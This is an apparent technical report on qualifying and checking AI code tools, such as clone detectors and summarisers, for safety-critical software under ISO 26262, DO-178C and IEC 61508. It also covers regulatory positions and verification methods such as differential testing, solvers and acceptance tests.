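Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar bottleneck in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Adopting three successive generations of AI tools raised the number of commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. The researchers attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as review.

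Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied Microsoft's open-source projects after the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The most active contributors reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits of their own. The tool is now very old, but the shift of work towards experienced reviewers resembles what He and colleagues found.

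Estimates of time saved have changed quickly. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In its later experiment, ten of the same developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the uncertainty ranged from 38% less to 9% more. METR considers the newer figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. The 2025 slowdown is not a reliable guide to current tools.

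### What a revert rate can reveal

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly as output doubled. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because developers would have had to undo many more changes if the tools had often broken the product in obvious ways.

Studies of open-source projects also show little sign of a general rise in reverts, although the rates depend heavily on what researchers count. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted 1.1% of commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against 1.6% of human commits. Another agent, OpenHands, had a revert rate 34% higher than the human rate. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) counts whole pull requests over 90 days and reports a revert rate of 10.5% for Claude Code. That was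 close to the human rate, but the sample was only 267 pull requests, so the odds of a revert could have been anywhere from 40% lower to 36% higher than for humans.

The same study found patterns associated with security weaknesses about twice as often in Claude Code's changes as in human ones. This difference did not show up in reverts.

Developers revert a change when they notice a problem, trace it to that change and find the change easier to undo than to correct. A subtle fault may meet none of these conditions. Developers also often correct a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Rahman and Shihab that developers modified agents' code less often than human code, but more often to correct it. At the company with the doubled output, pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster than pull requests overall, but He et al. could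 not tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new code.

A 90-day count would also miss many faults because developers discover them later. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) examines Linux kernel repairs that fixed only part of a problem. Developers discovered most of these incomplete repairs within 50 to 200 days, but one took 1,564 days.

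Revert rates are least informative about missed clones. In the incubator example, the engineer's repair to the display routine was correct, so nobody would revert it, and even a complete record of reverts would not show that the detector had missed a clone.

A steady revert rate can also hide a growing number of faults. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a month, reverts 20 and unknowingly lets through one dangerous fault. If it doubles its output at the same quality, it reverts 40 changes, which is still 2%, but the people who depend on the software face two new dangerous faults each month instead of one.

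*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) uses a better measure: it traces bug fixes back to the changes that probably introduced the bugs. Agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to contain such changes. This is good evidence that the agents were not much worse than people on ordinary projects, though this measure also covers only bugs that someone has found and fixed.

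### When the tools pay for themselves

A tool can save work even when most of its reports are false. If engineers catch every false report and missed clones create no extra work, the tool breaks even when its precision equals k / s, where k is the time needed to check a report and s is the time saved per real clone. With five minutes per check and an hour saved per real clone, the break-even precision is 5/60, or 8.3%. The detector with 4,990 false reports has a precision of 8.7%, so it would save slightly more time than engineers spend checking its reports.

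The case for narrow searches is much stronger. Checking the ten or so false reports from a search for copies of one dangerous function takes 50 minutes. If a copy found later would take a 40-hour week to deal with, the search is worth the time as long as it has at least a 2% chance of finding a faulty copy that the engineer would otherwise have missed. When re-verification takes more work, a missed clone adds more work later, but each extra clone found also saves more.

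This argument holds only if engineers use the detector in addition to their own search. If their search finds 95% of the copies and the detector finds 90%, replacing the search with the detector doubles the share of missed copies from 5% to 10%. Using both leaves only 0.5% missed if their misses are independent. The misses will often overlap, since people and detectors both have trouble with code that looks different, but the detector still helps whenever it finds a copy the engineer missed.

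Checking must also be much quicker than doing the job without the tool. An engineer can compare two short functions in minutes, but finding them in a million lines could take days. Summaries offer less of a saving, because the only full check is to read the code they were meant to spare the engineer from reading. A summary can still save time by showing an engineer which of twenty modules to read first. If the engineer relies on it to change a module without reading the code, the time saved comes from skipping the check, and the consequences of any false statement fall under the last term of the formula. Code that a model wrote may also take longer to check, since engineers tend to understand it less well than their own.

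The closest published test of whether an error-prone learned tool saves money is on defect prediction. *Exploring the relationship between performance metrics and cost saving potential* (2021) applied a cost model to six prediction methods and found that, at the median, they could not save money in 46% of cases. In the other cases, a profit was possible only if the team could estimate quite accurately how much a defect costs compared with checking code. Those methods are old, but teams still need a good estimate, and few are likely to have one for a fault that has not yet caused a failure.

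Finally, the team needs time to act on what the tool finds. *SoK* (2026), a study of bugs in operating-system kernels, reports that automatic testing can find bugs within seconds, but that the median time from first crash to repair has stayed at 15 to 25 days since 2019 despite better tools for finding bugs. A maintenance team with a similar backlog would gain little from a longer list of clones until it had more people to repair them.

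## How safety standards classify tools that can introduce or miss faults

The safety standards for cars, aircraft and industrial control use different levels and terms, but they share the principle that a tool needs qualification if the team relies on its output without another check and a wrong output could put a fault into the product or leave one there.

Teams therefore classify each use of a tool separately, so the same summariser may need no evidence for one job and the strictest evidence for another.

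### Cars: ISO 26262

Part 8 of ISO 26262 (2018), the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires a team to answer two questions about each use of a tool.

- Tool impact (TI): could a malfunction of the tool introduce an error into a safety-related part of the vehicle, or fail to detect one? If the team can argue that it could not, the answer is TI1. In every other case it is TI2.
- Tool error detection (TD): how confident is the team that something would prevent or catch the wrong output? High confidence is TD1, medium is TD2, and anything lower is TD3.

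Together the answers give a tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name "tool confidence level" (TCL) is confusing because a higher level means the tool needs more evidence, not that it deserves more confidence. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification.

A tool's mistakes can be caught anywhere in the process, for example by a later test, a review or a second tool. A team can therefore move a tool from TCL3 to TCL1 without changing it, by adding a check that would very probably catch its mistakes.

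For the two higher levels, the standard lists four methods of qualification. How strongly it recommends each one depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A for the least demanding functions to D for the most demanding. It "highly recommends" the methods for these levels:

| Method | At TCL2 | At TCL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence from earlier use of the tool | ASIL A to C | ASIL A and B |
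| Evaluation of how the maker developed the tool | ASIL A to C | ASIL A and B |
| Validation, mainly by testing the tool against its requirements | ASIL D | ASIL C and D |
| Development of the tool under a safety standard | ASIL D | ASIL C and D |

### Aircraft: DO-178C and DO-330

DO-178C (2011), the main standard for airborne software, grades software by the worst effect of its failure, from level A (catastrophic) down to level D (minor), with a level E for software that has no effect on safety. A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes. Three criteria then describe what the tool could do wrong:

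- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A code generator is the usual example.
- Criterion 2: the tool automates a verification step and could miss an error, and the team also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing some *other* verification or development step.
- Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error, but the team drops nothing beyond the step that the tool automates.

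Suppose a static analyser looks for divisions by zero. If its clean result replaces only the manual search for them, criterion 3 applies. If the team also uses that result to skip some tests with abnormal inputs, criterion 2 applies.

The criterion and the software level together give a tool qualification level (TQL). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, of meeting its rules. Its guidance on airborne software, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), gives these levels:

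| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the work required for each level. TQL-1 is the strictest and requires about as much rigour as level A software. At TQL-5, the team must show that the tool does what they need in their own working environment, but they need no evidence of how the maker built it.

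Maintainers often work on programs older than DO-178C. If the authorities approved a program under either of the standard's two 1980s versions, EASA expects a team adding a new tool to apply the DO-178C criteria. If they approved it under the 1992 version, DO-178B, the team can sometimes keep its old qualification process. DO-178B recognised only development and verification tools. To claim equivalence to DO-178C, a team must requalify an old verification tool if the tool's current use requires TQL-4.

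### Industrial control, railways and medical devices

IEC 61508 (2010) sorts offline tools, meaning those that support development and don't run in the finished system, into three classes:

| Class | What the tool's output can do | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Cannot contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code | Text editor, requirements tool that generates no code |
| T2 | Can fail to reveal a defect but cannot directly create one | Static analyser, tool that measures test coverage |
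| T3 | Can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code | Compiler |

For T2 and T3 tools, the team needs documentation that clearly defines the tool's behaviour, and must assess how far it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail. For T3 tools, the team also needs evidence that the tool matches its documentation, from a record of successful use, validation, or both. Without that evidence, the team may still use the tool if effective measures guard against the faults it could cause.

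Under IEC 61508, other checks do not change a tool's class. The team considers them afterwards, when it assesses how much it relies on the tool. In the car and aircraft standards, checks count earlier. Under ISO 26262, for example, a good check lowers the tool's level.

The European railway software standard, EN 50716 (2023), uses the same three classes. Medical-device standards have no comparable classes. IEC 62304, which covers the life cycle of medical software, requires manufacturers to control the versions of tools that could affect the software. ISO 13485, on quality management, requires them to validate the software used in their quality system, in proportion to the risk. A manufacturer of infusion pumps therefore has to justify its use of each tool without a predefined class.

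### One summariser in three jobs

Suppose a team maintains an old engine controller. Its backup speed check rejects a speed of exactly 800, as in the earlier example, although the designers meant it to accept that speed. The team could use a code summariser to help them read the code, to write missing requirements, or to justify skipping a review.

As a reading aid, the summariser helps an engineer find the right module. The engineer then reads the code before changing it, and the team does all its usual reviews and tests. A false summary could still mislead the engineer, so TI1 would be hard to defend under ISO 26262, but the later steps should give TD1 and therefore TCL1. The tool needs no qualification under DO-178C because it replaces no required step, and it best fits T1 under IEC 61508. These classifications no longer apply if engineers start making changes from the summaries alone,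 even if the plan on file still describes a reading aid.

Old programs often lack written requirements, so writing them is a realistic job for a model. In the talk *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, gives as an example of AI's use in safety work identifying what existing code is for and writing requirements to match. Engineers then test against those requirements and use them to judge later changes, so a mistake in one requirement can spread to both the tests and the later changes.

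If nobody checks the requirements against another source, this use is TI2 and TD3, which gives TCL3. The classification is less clear under the other two standards, but criterion 1 in DO-178C and T3 in IEC 61508 are the safer readings, because a summariser supplies content that indirectly shapes the code. A team could claim that criterion 1 doesn't apply because requirements are not code. IEC 61508 lists requirements tools under T1, but those tools store what people write. Under DO-178C, the summariser needs no qualification if the team reviews each requirement as the standard prescribes.

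The review has to use something other than the code. A summariser that describes the backup check accurately will write "shall accept speeds above 800", which turns the fault into a requirement, and every test that engineers derive from it will pass. A summariser that guesses the designers' intent might write "800 or above" and expose the fault, but guessing could also produce a requirement that nobody had. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) shows a similar circularity in a generated unit test for a temperature routine. The test got its expected value by calling the routine under test, so it could never fail.

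In the last job, the summariser describes the code before and after each change, and the team skips human code review if the descriptions show only the intended change. The tool can then miss a fault that a reviewer might have seen, as GPT-5.2's summaries missed some of the mutations described earlier. Under ISO 26262 this use is TI2, with TCL2 if later tests give medium confidence of catching the fault and TCL3 if they give less. Under DO-178C it is criterion 3, or criterion 2 if the team also drops tests because the summaries look right. Under IEC 61508 it is T2.

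For an aircraft program at level A, the classifications would be:

| Use of the summariser | ISO 26262 | DO-178C, level A | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading aid, with all the usual checks | TCL1 | No qualification | T1 |
| Author of requirements that nobody checks | TCL3 | TQL-1, if criterion 1 applies | T3 on the safer reading |
| Replacement for code review | TCL2 or TCL3 | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if tests go too | T2 |

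In the aircraft column, a tool that can miss a fault faces much more lenient requirements than one that can insert a fault. That makes sense if other verification steps remain, but it is less reassuring if the team drops the only step likely to find a particular kind of fault, which is why criterion 2 exists.

### A clone detector that has to find every copy

Suppose a team repairs a dangerous routine and uses a clone detector to find every other copy that needs the repair. If the detector reports a function that is not a copy, the engineer will open that function and probably notice the error, so the chance of detection is good. If it misses a real copy, nobody has a reason to look at that copy. Classification under ISO 26262 depends on the tool's possible malfunctions, and here the missed copy determines the result. When the detector's list is the team's only search, the use is rated TI2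 and TD3, which gives TCL3.

The detector could miss an error, so DO-178C places it under criterion 3, at TQL-5, if its list of copies replaces only the manual search. If the team also uses the list to decide which modules it need not retest, it is cutting a different step, so criterion 2 applies, with TQL-4 for software at levels A and B. IEC 61508 classifies the detector as T2.

The classification changes if the team still does the full search itself and uses the detector only as an addition. The tool then replaces none of the team's work, and if it misses a copy, the team is no worse off than without it. Under DO-178C the tool needs no qualification, and under ISO 26262 the team has a good argument for TCL1, provided that its own search is adequate without the tool. The earlier cost calculation also favoured this arrangement.

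The classification becomes stricter if an AI agent finds the copies and edits them itself. Its output is then part of the program, and unless people verify the edits, criterion 1 and T3 apply. For level A software, that means TQL-1 instead of TQL-5, even if the search for copies works the same way.

### Why learned tools fit the methods badly

Qualification tests compare a tool with a specification of what it should do. For a checker that enforces a coding rule, the specification is the rule. For the clone detector, it might be "report every function that does the same job as this one", which no program can always do, by Rice's theorem. For a summariser, "describe the code accurately" doesn't specify how much detail is enough. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists the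 lack of a specification written in advance among the problems of verifying AI systems, along with limited test coverage, unpredictability and drift.

A team could write a narrower requirement, such as "miss no more than 1% of copies", which is testable but needs a large test. By the 3/n rule of thumb used earlier, the tool would have to find about 300 known clones without a miss to support a miss rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to support one below 0.1%. The test clones would also have to resemble the copies in the team's own program, and few teams are likely to have even 300 labelled semantic clones.

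Varying outputs weaken the tests further. A model can give different verdicts on the same pair of programs, as o4-mini did, so a tool could pass a qualification test and then fail when the test is repeated. This problem is the easiest to fix, because a team can run a fixed model on its own computers with settings that make the output repeatable. The tool will still make errors, but it will repeat them each time it gets the same input, so the team can document them.

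IEC 61508 requires teams to qualify each new version of a tool, though they can reuse earlier evidence if the differences are unlikely to matter. EASA says a change impact analysis should cover new tool versions and new ways of using a tool. Both tasks are harder with machine-learning models, because the supplier of an online model may replace it without much notice, and nobody can list the differences between two sets of weights the way a compiler's maker can list changes to a compiler. The prompt is in practice part of the tool, so rewording it creates a new version. Freezing the model and prompt avoids these problems, but a team that had qualified GPT-4 for summaries would then have had to keep using it after the much more accurate GPT-5.2 came out.

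Past success is also weaker evidence for a learned tool than for a compiler. ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 both accept a record of use in similar conditions as evidence, which works well for a compiler because many different programs exercise the same rules. A learned detector's error rate depends on what the code does, as the tests on unfamiliar functionality showed, so ten years of good results on engine controllers might be weak evidence of how it will perform on its first braking program.

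Engineers who work with these standards see obstacles to qualifying machine-learning tools. Charrier argues that approximate, probabilistic results don't suit qualification processes built on predictability, and asks whether anyone can estimate a tool's false positives and false negatives. He concludes that "we need a human in the loop" until the qualification standard changes. Seres calls DO-330 qualification "currently not feasible for LLMs", but works for Astra Labs, which has an interest in that conclusion because it sells an LLM product for this market that depends on human review instead of qualification.

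The conclusion that machine-learning tools cannot be qualified is probably too sweeping for TQL-5, where the team has to show that the tool meets the requirements for its use but not how the model learned. A frozen clone detector with a narrow job, such as finding near-copies of one family of routines, might meet those requirements. The conclusion looks much safer for TQL-1 to TQL-3, where the evidence includes the tool's design and development, because a general-purpose LLM has no design that an assessor could trace to requirements.

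### Rules for AI in the product and for AI tools

Most new rules on AI in safety-critical systems concern models that run inside the product, such as a camera system that recognises a runway. A clone detector runs outside the product, as a tool for maintaining its code. Rules for models inside the product are easy to confuse with rules for tools because the same organisations write both, often in the same documents.

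The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI by how it is used. Usage level A covers AI inside a safety-related system, and level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing one. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that affects it indirectly, and level D covers AI that has no effect on it. Levels A and B are each split by whether automated decision-making is possible. A summariser or clone detector would normally fall under B2, which covers development use without automated decisions.

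The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards suffice for class I. Class II needs additional methods, and for class III no adequate methods were known when the report came out. According to the report, deep-learning models are likely to fall into class II or III. If an LLM belongs in class III, using it only as a development tool makes no difference, because the report contains no adequate methods for level B either.

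The successor is a series numbered ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, its scope includes AI that people use "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions". *AI-based Tooling*, a set of slides from a June 2026 workshop held by ELISA, a project that promotes Linux in safety applications, lists an appendix in the draft series that covers classifying and qualifying AI tools. The appendix was still a draft then, but it could matter more to users of clone detectors and summarisers than anything else in preparation.

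### EASA's position on AI tools

The clearest official statement is in a paper EASA (2026) wrote for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026: "tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". An organisation that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This extends the existing principle to AI tools.

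An engineer who opens every function on a clone detector's list has verified the reported copies but hasn't checked for copies the detector missed. To fully verify the output, the team also has to search for other copies by a method that doesn't depend on the detector. Fully verifying a code summary means comparing each statement the engineer will rely on with the code, or with a test of what the code does.

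EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", because people can trust a system too much or too little. The warning is about AI systems in general, but it also applies to Charrier's interim solution. A reviewer who approves 200 generated requirements in an afternoon is in the loop but may be trusting the tool too much.

The paper is a contribution to an international discussion, not a rule. EASA's formal work is at several stages:

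- EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.
- Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI came out in June 2026, and comments were due by 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as an extension to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.
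- Tools have a strand of their own. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, shows "AI-based tools" beside the rulemaking and the concept paper in a phase of work that runs from 2024 to 2027.

A maintenance team therefore can't assume that the new rules, when they arrive, will settle how to qualify a summariser.

### The aviation standard for machine learning

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have been working together on AI since 2019. Their main document, ED-324/ARP6983, has been delayed. In August 2025, after the first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, they planned to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases should follow in mid-2027.

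SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the standard's seventh draft, describes a process for aircraft and air-traffic systems that contain machine learning. The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and it excludes the two most critical software levels, A and B. Its publication will do little for users of clone detectors. A general-purpose LLM that helps an engineer maintain a level A program is also outside its scope, both because of the type of model and because of the program's level. DO-178C and DO-330 still apply to that use as written.

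### The FAA's position

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also distinguishes between AI that must itself be safe and AI that helps to make aircraft safe. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is mainly about AI in aircraft, but one of its five areas of work is using AI to improve safety processes, including system development and testing. It also states that responsibility stays with the designer and never passes to the AI, so a maintenance team cannot excuse a missed fault by blaming the tool.

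The FAA appears to have no rule aimed at AI tools that manufacturers use. Its *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) covers only the agency's employees and contractors, and its cancellation date was 23 March 2026. In *BWB and AI*, the consultancy JDA Solutions finds no FAA rule or advisory circular for an aircraft designed with AI. It expects the agency to treat AI outputs as ordinary design data that must meet existing requirements. The gap is smaller for software tools, because the FAA's circular on DO-178C closely matches EASA's.

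Until specific rules exist, a team also needs to know which of its documents an AI tool helped write. Seres recommends tracing every AI-generated item and recording whether someone has reviewed it. Without that record, later engineers can't tell an unreviewed AI-generated requirement from one that a colleague wrote and checked.

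## Ways to check a tool's output before relying on it

An engineer can check a tool's verdict on whether two pieces of code are clones by running both, and can check a code summary by testing whether its statements are true. A check helps most when its errors have different causes from the tool's. Researchers have tried several such checks on ordinary software, but no trial in a certified safety project appears to have been published.

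### Running both pieces of code

Two functions are not equivalent if they return different results for the same input, but they may agree on every input tried and still differ on another.

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *HyClone*, built a detector for Python around this test. An LLM first judges each pair. If it answers "not a clone", the HyClone tool takes three more steps:

1. The LLM writes test inputs for each function, and HyClone discards those that cause an error.
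2. HyClone runs both functions on both sets of inputs.
3. It changes the verdict to "clone" if the outputs match on at least 80% of each set.

On 751 pairs, with 16 test cases, HyClone raised GPT-4o-mini's recall from 0.06 to 0.81 and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.58 to 0.85. Precision fell slightly, from 0.53 to 0.51 and from 0.54 to 0.50, so about half of the reported clones were still wrong. HyClone never runs the pairs that the LLM accepted, so it can't remove the LLM's own false positives.

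These settings suit a search for possible copies, but they are too loose for deciding whether one function can replace another. The main and backup speed checks differ only at 800. Even if 800 were one of 16 inputs, the outputs would match on the other 15 (94%), and the pair would pass. Discarding inputs that cause errors can also hide a difference in how two functions handle bad data.

Before replacing a function, an engineer should check that the new version's outputs, including errors, all match the original's, and should test the values around each limit. Random inputs are a poor substitute, because a thousand random speeds between 0 and 7,000 would include 800 only about 13% of the time. A short script can find the numbers 800 and 6,000 in the code and test each of them along with its neighbours, without relying on an LLM to identify them.

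Some functions have so few possible inputs that a computer can try them all. The incubator's sensor returns only 1,024 different readings. A test could feed all of them to the old display routine and the heater routine, and the matching temperatures would reveal the copy that the detector missed. The team would have to test routines outside the detector's list, but it could run each suitable function once on the same readings and group the functions whose outputs match.

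This kind of test compares only what it records, so it would miss a difference in timing or memory use unless the team measured those too. Testing code that controls hardware also requires a simulator, which may itself be wrong.

### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution runs code with symbols in place of numbers and collects the conditions that lead to each path through the code. *Integrated Reasoning Engine for Pointer-related Code Clone Detection* (Xue, Mei and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to filter reports about C code that works with pointers (variables that hold memory addresses).

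Twin-Finder+ checks pairs of code pieces that its detector has matched as similar. For each piece, it works out the conditions that keep memory access inside an array, such as `i < length`. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, then checks whether the two sets of conditions are equivalent. If they are not, Twin-Finder+ rejects the pair, adjusts the detector's weights to push such pairs apart, and searches again.

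This removed an average of 91.69% of false positives across three programs: 99.32% in the compression program bzip2, 89.0% in the web server thttpd and 86.74% in the web browser Links. But a "false positive" here means a pair with different memory conditions. A function that adds up an array and one that finds its largest element can have the same conditions, so they would count as true clones. The 91.69% therefore doesn't measure how well the tool rejects pairs that do different jobs.

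The researchers did not measure missed clones, which they considered "not critical in security perspective", although these matter most to an engineer who has to repair every copy.

A good filter could still reduce misses indirectly, by removing enough false matches to make a lower similarity threshold practical. In a speech-recognition program, lowering the required similarity from 1.00 to 0.80 raised the number of true clones found by a conventional detector from 1,495 to 3,526, but also added 903 false ones. In Links, Twin-Finder+ matched two places in one function that copied text without checking whether the program had obtained memory for it, a match that would be useful to a maintainer who had repaired only one of them.

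### Proving that two routines are equivalent

For short routines, a solver can often settle the question completely. To compare the main and backup speed checks, an engineer asks it for a whole number x that makes this true:

(800 ≤ x and x ≤ 6000) ≠ (800 < x and x ≤ 6000)

The solver returns 800, an input for which the two functions give different results. An engineer can confirm this by running both. For `rpm_ok` and `rpm_in_range`, the solver finds that no such input exists, which proves that they return the same result for every input.

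A computer that made 100 million comparisons a second could also try every value of a single 32-bit integer input in 43 seconds. With two such inputs, it would need more than 5,800 years to try every pair of values, so a solver becomes much more useful.

Loops and complicated memory use can make a solver run out of time, and Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every pair of programs. The team should treat "no answer" as "not verified". An LLM can help by writing the proof, as in the Mandelbrot example, because the checking software rejects a false step whether a person or an LLM wrote it.

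A proof also covers only the behaviour the engineer has described to the solver, and that description may leave out timing and hardware. And two equivalent routines can both be wrong. The incubator's old display routine and heater routine were equivalent because both lacked the range check.

### Turning a summary into tests

Kang and colleagues proposed testing the comments that a model generates. An LLM receives the comment and the method's name and parameters, but not the method's body. It turns the comment into statements of the form "when this happens, the method does that", then writes three tests for each statement. The project's test software runs the tests.

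According to one code comment, a method returned `null` for an unknown column name. The LLM wrote a test that called the method with an unknown name, and the method threw an exception instead. The failed test showed the developer which statement in the comment was wrong.

Each result changes the odds that the comment is accurate. If p₁ is the share of tests that pass for accurate comments and p₂ is the share for inaccurate ones, then:

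new odds = old odds × (p₁ / p₂)^passes × ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂))^failures

Suppose a correct comment has a 0.8 chance of passing a test and an incorrect one has a 0.6 chance. A pass then multiplies the odds that the comment is correct by 1.33, and a failure multiplies them by 0.5. In the experiment, the method worked best when a failure counted at least ten times as much as a pass, because a comment with one false statement can still pass most of its tests.

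In one study, a filter based on tests written by GPT-3.5 removed 46% of the inaccurate code comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones at one cut-off. If a team had 300 comments, 100 of them inaccurate, the filter would discard 102 comments and leave 54 inaccurate and 144 accurate ones, lowering the inaccurate share from 33% to 27%. That is a small gain, though a current model would probably write better tests. Nine other methods, including asking the model whether its comment matched the code, did worse, and none had a statistically significant link with accuracy.

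Testing a code summary is more useful if the engineer tests only the statements that a planned change depends on. To test the summary's statement that `stop_on_air` stops the pump, the engineer would simulate air, call the function and check whether the motor had stopped when the function returned. The test would fail because the function only sets a variable.

A failed test shows that the summary and the code disagree, but the fault may be in the summary, the code or the test. The expected result has to come from the summary, because a test that takes it from the code will pass even if the summary is wrong. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording who chose the input, who decided the expected output and what confirmed it.

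Tests of this kind check only what a summary states, so they can't find omissions. If a summary leaves out that a function restarts a safety timer, none of these tests will check for the restart.

### An acceptance test for one project

A team can also measure how often a summariser hides a dangerous detail in its own code. Suppose it maintains an infusion pump's C code and wants one model, with one prompt, to explain functions before engineers change them. It could adapt the mutation method described earlier:

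1. Draw 60 functions at random from the program, leaving out any that the team used to develop the prompt.
2. Make one small change in each: a different limit in 20, a different comparison in 20 and a deleted statement in 20. Run a test to confirm that each change alters the function's behaviour.
3. For each function, write a question whose answer the change has altered, such as "Can the pump start when the volume is 0?"
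4. Add 20 unchanged functions with similar questions, so that nobody can assume every function contains a fault.
5. Have the model summarise all 80 functions. An engineer who has not seen the code answers the questions from the summaries alone. For a changed function, a wrong answer or no answer counts as a miss.
6. Accept the summariser only if there are no misses among the 60 changed functions.

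The questions replace the before-and-after comparison in the original study, which a maintainer normally can't make.

A pass gives about 95% confidence that the tool's miss rate is below 5%, by the 3/n rule used earlier. GPT-5.2 missed about 15% of changes in the original study, and a tool with that miss rate would pass about once in 14,000 attempts.

The rule is also hard on good tools. One with a true miss rate of only 1% would fail 45% of the time. A larger test can allow a few misses and still support the same 5% limit:

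| Misses allowed | Trials | Chance that a tool with a 1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If the tool fails and the team rewords the prompt, the retest needs a new sample. Even a new sample does not fully solve the problem, because each retest gives the tool another chance to pass by luck. A tool with a 5% miss rate has a 38% chance of passing at least one of ten separate 60-trial tests.

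A miss rate below 5% is low enough for a tool that helps engineers find the right module, but not for one that lets them skip reading the code. If they relied on 200 summaries a year for a critical detail, a 5% miss rate would mean ten wrong or missing details. The measured rate also applies only to the kinds of change tested, and real faults may be harder to notice.

For a clone detector, the team could use 60 known copies instead of mutations, including some that engineers have rewritten.

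### Thresholds, versions, logs and labels

Some controls apply to the whole process instead of a single output. The simplest is to have the tool abstain when its confidence is low, so that a person decides. A detector that listed every pair scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 as "uncertain" would have flagged the incubator's heater routine, which scored 0.38, for the engineer to review. Abstaining can't catch errors made with high confidence, and the scores need to be calibrated on the team's own code.

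Using the same model version keeps test results relevant, but changing any other part of the evaluation can also change the result. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists seven things that define an evaluation: the task, the context supplied, the model, its tools, the checks, the number of retries allowed and the help people gave.

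In *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs*, Petrovic and Knoll (2026) used GPT-4o to turn requirements for a car's sensors into settings for a driving simulator. Its first attempts were completely correct 80% of the time when related requirements were grouped together, but only 10% of the time when the same requirements were shuffled.

After each update to the model or prompt, the team should repeat its acceptance test with a fresh sample. Rerunning the old sample is also useful because it shows whether the update has brought back errors that the previous version avoided.

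Logs limit the damage from errors, though they do not prevent them. An engineer who finds a false summary can use the log to find other changes that relied on the same model and prompt. A useful entry records the exact code version, the prompt, the output and the person who accepted it.

Labels on machine-written text help later readers in a similar way. Ji (2026), in *AI as Consumer and Participant*, argues that engineering tools should mark AI-assisted content and that teams need explicit rules for when a person has verified it. Ji gives an illustrative design model that requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres. That would take a deceleration of about 3.9 g, more than tyres can deliver on any road. The design model held no record of where the figure came from or whether anyone had checked it. A saved code summary could create the same problem, so its label should show that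 it is machine-written, along with the date, the code version and whether an engineer has verified it.

### Hazard analysis of the tool itself

Safety engineers use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangerous interactions between parts of a system, even when no part has broken. They list the losses to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. Then they ask whether each control action could be unsafe if it is missing, happens when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stops too soon, or lasts too long. They turn each unsafe case into a safety constraint.

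Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to an LLM tool that itself carries out STPA. The controllers in their analysis included the model, the automatic checks on its output and the engineer. The hazards included an unlogged request to the model, results from different model versions, and a report sent out with unresolved errors. The resulting constraints require logs, fixed model versions, protection against tampered input and a block on exporting reports that fail the checks. An engineer can override the block only by giving a written reason, which the tool records.

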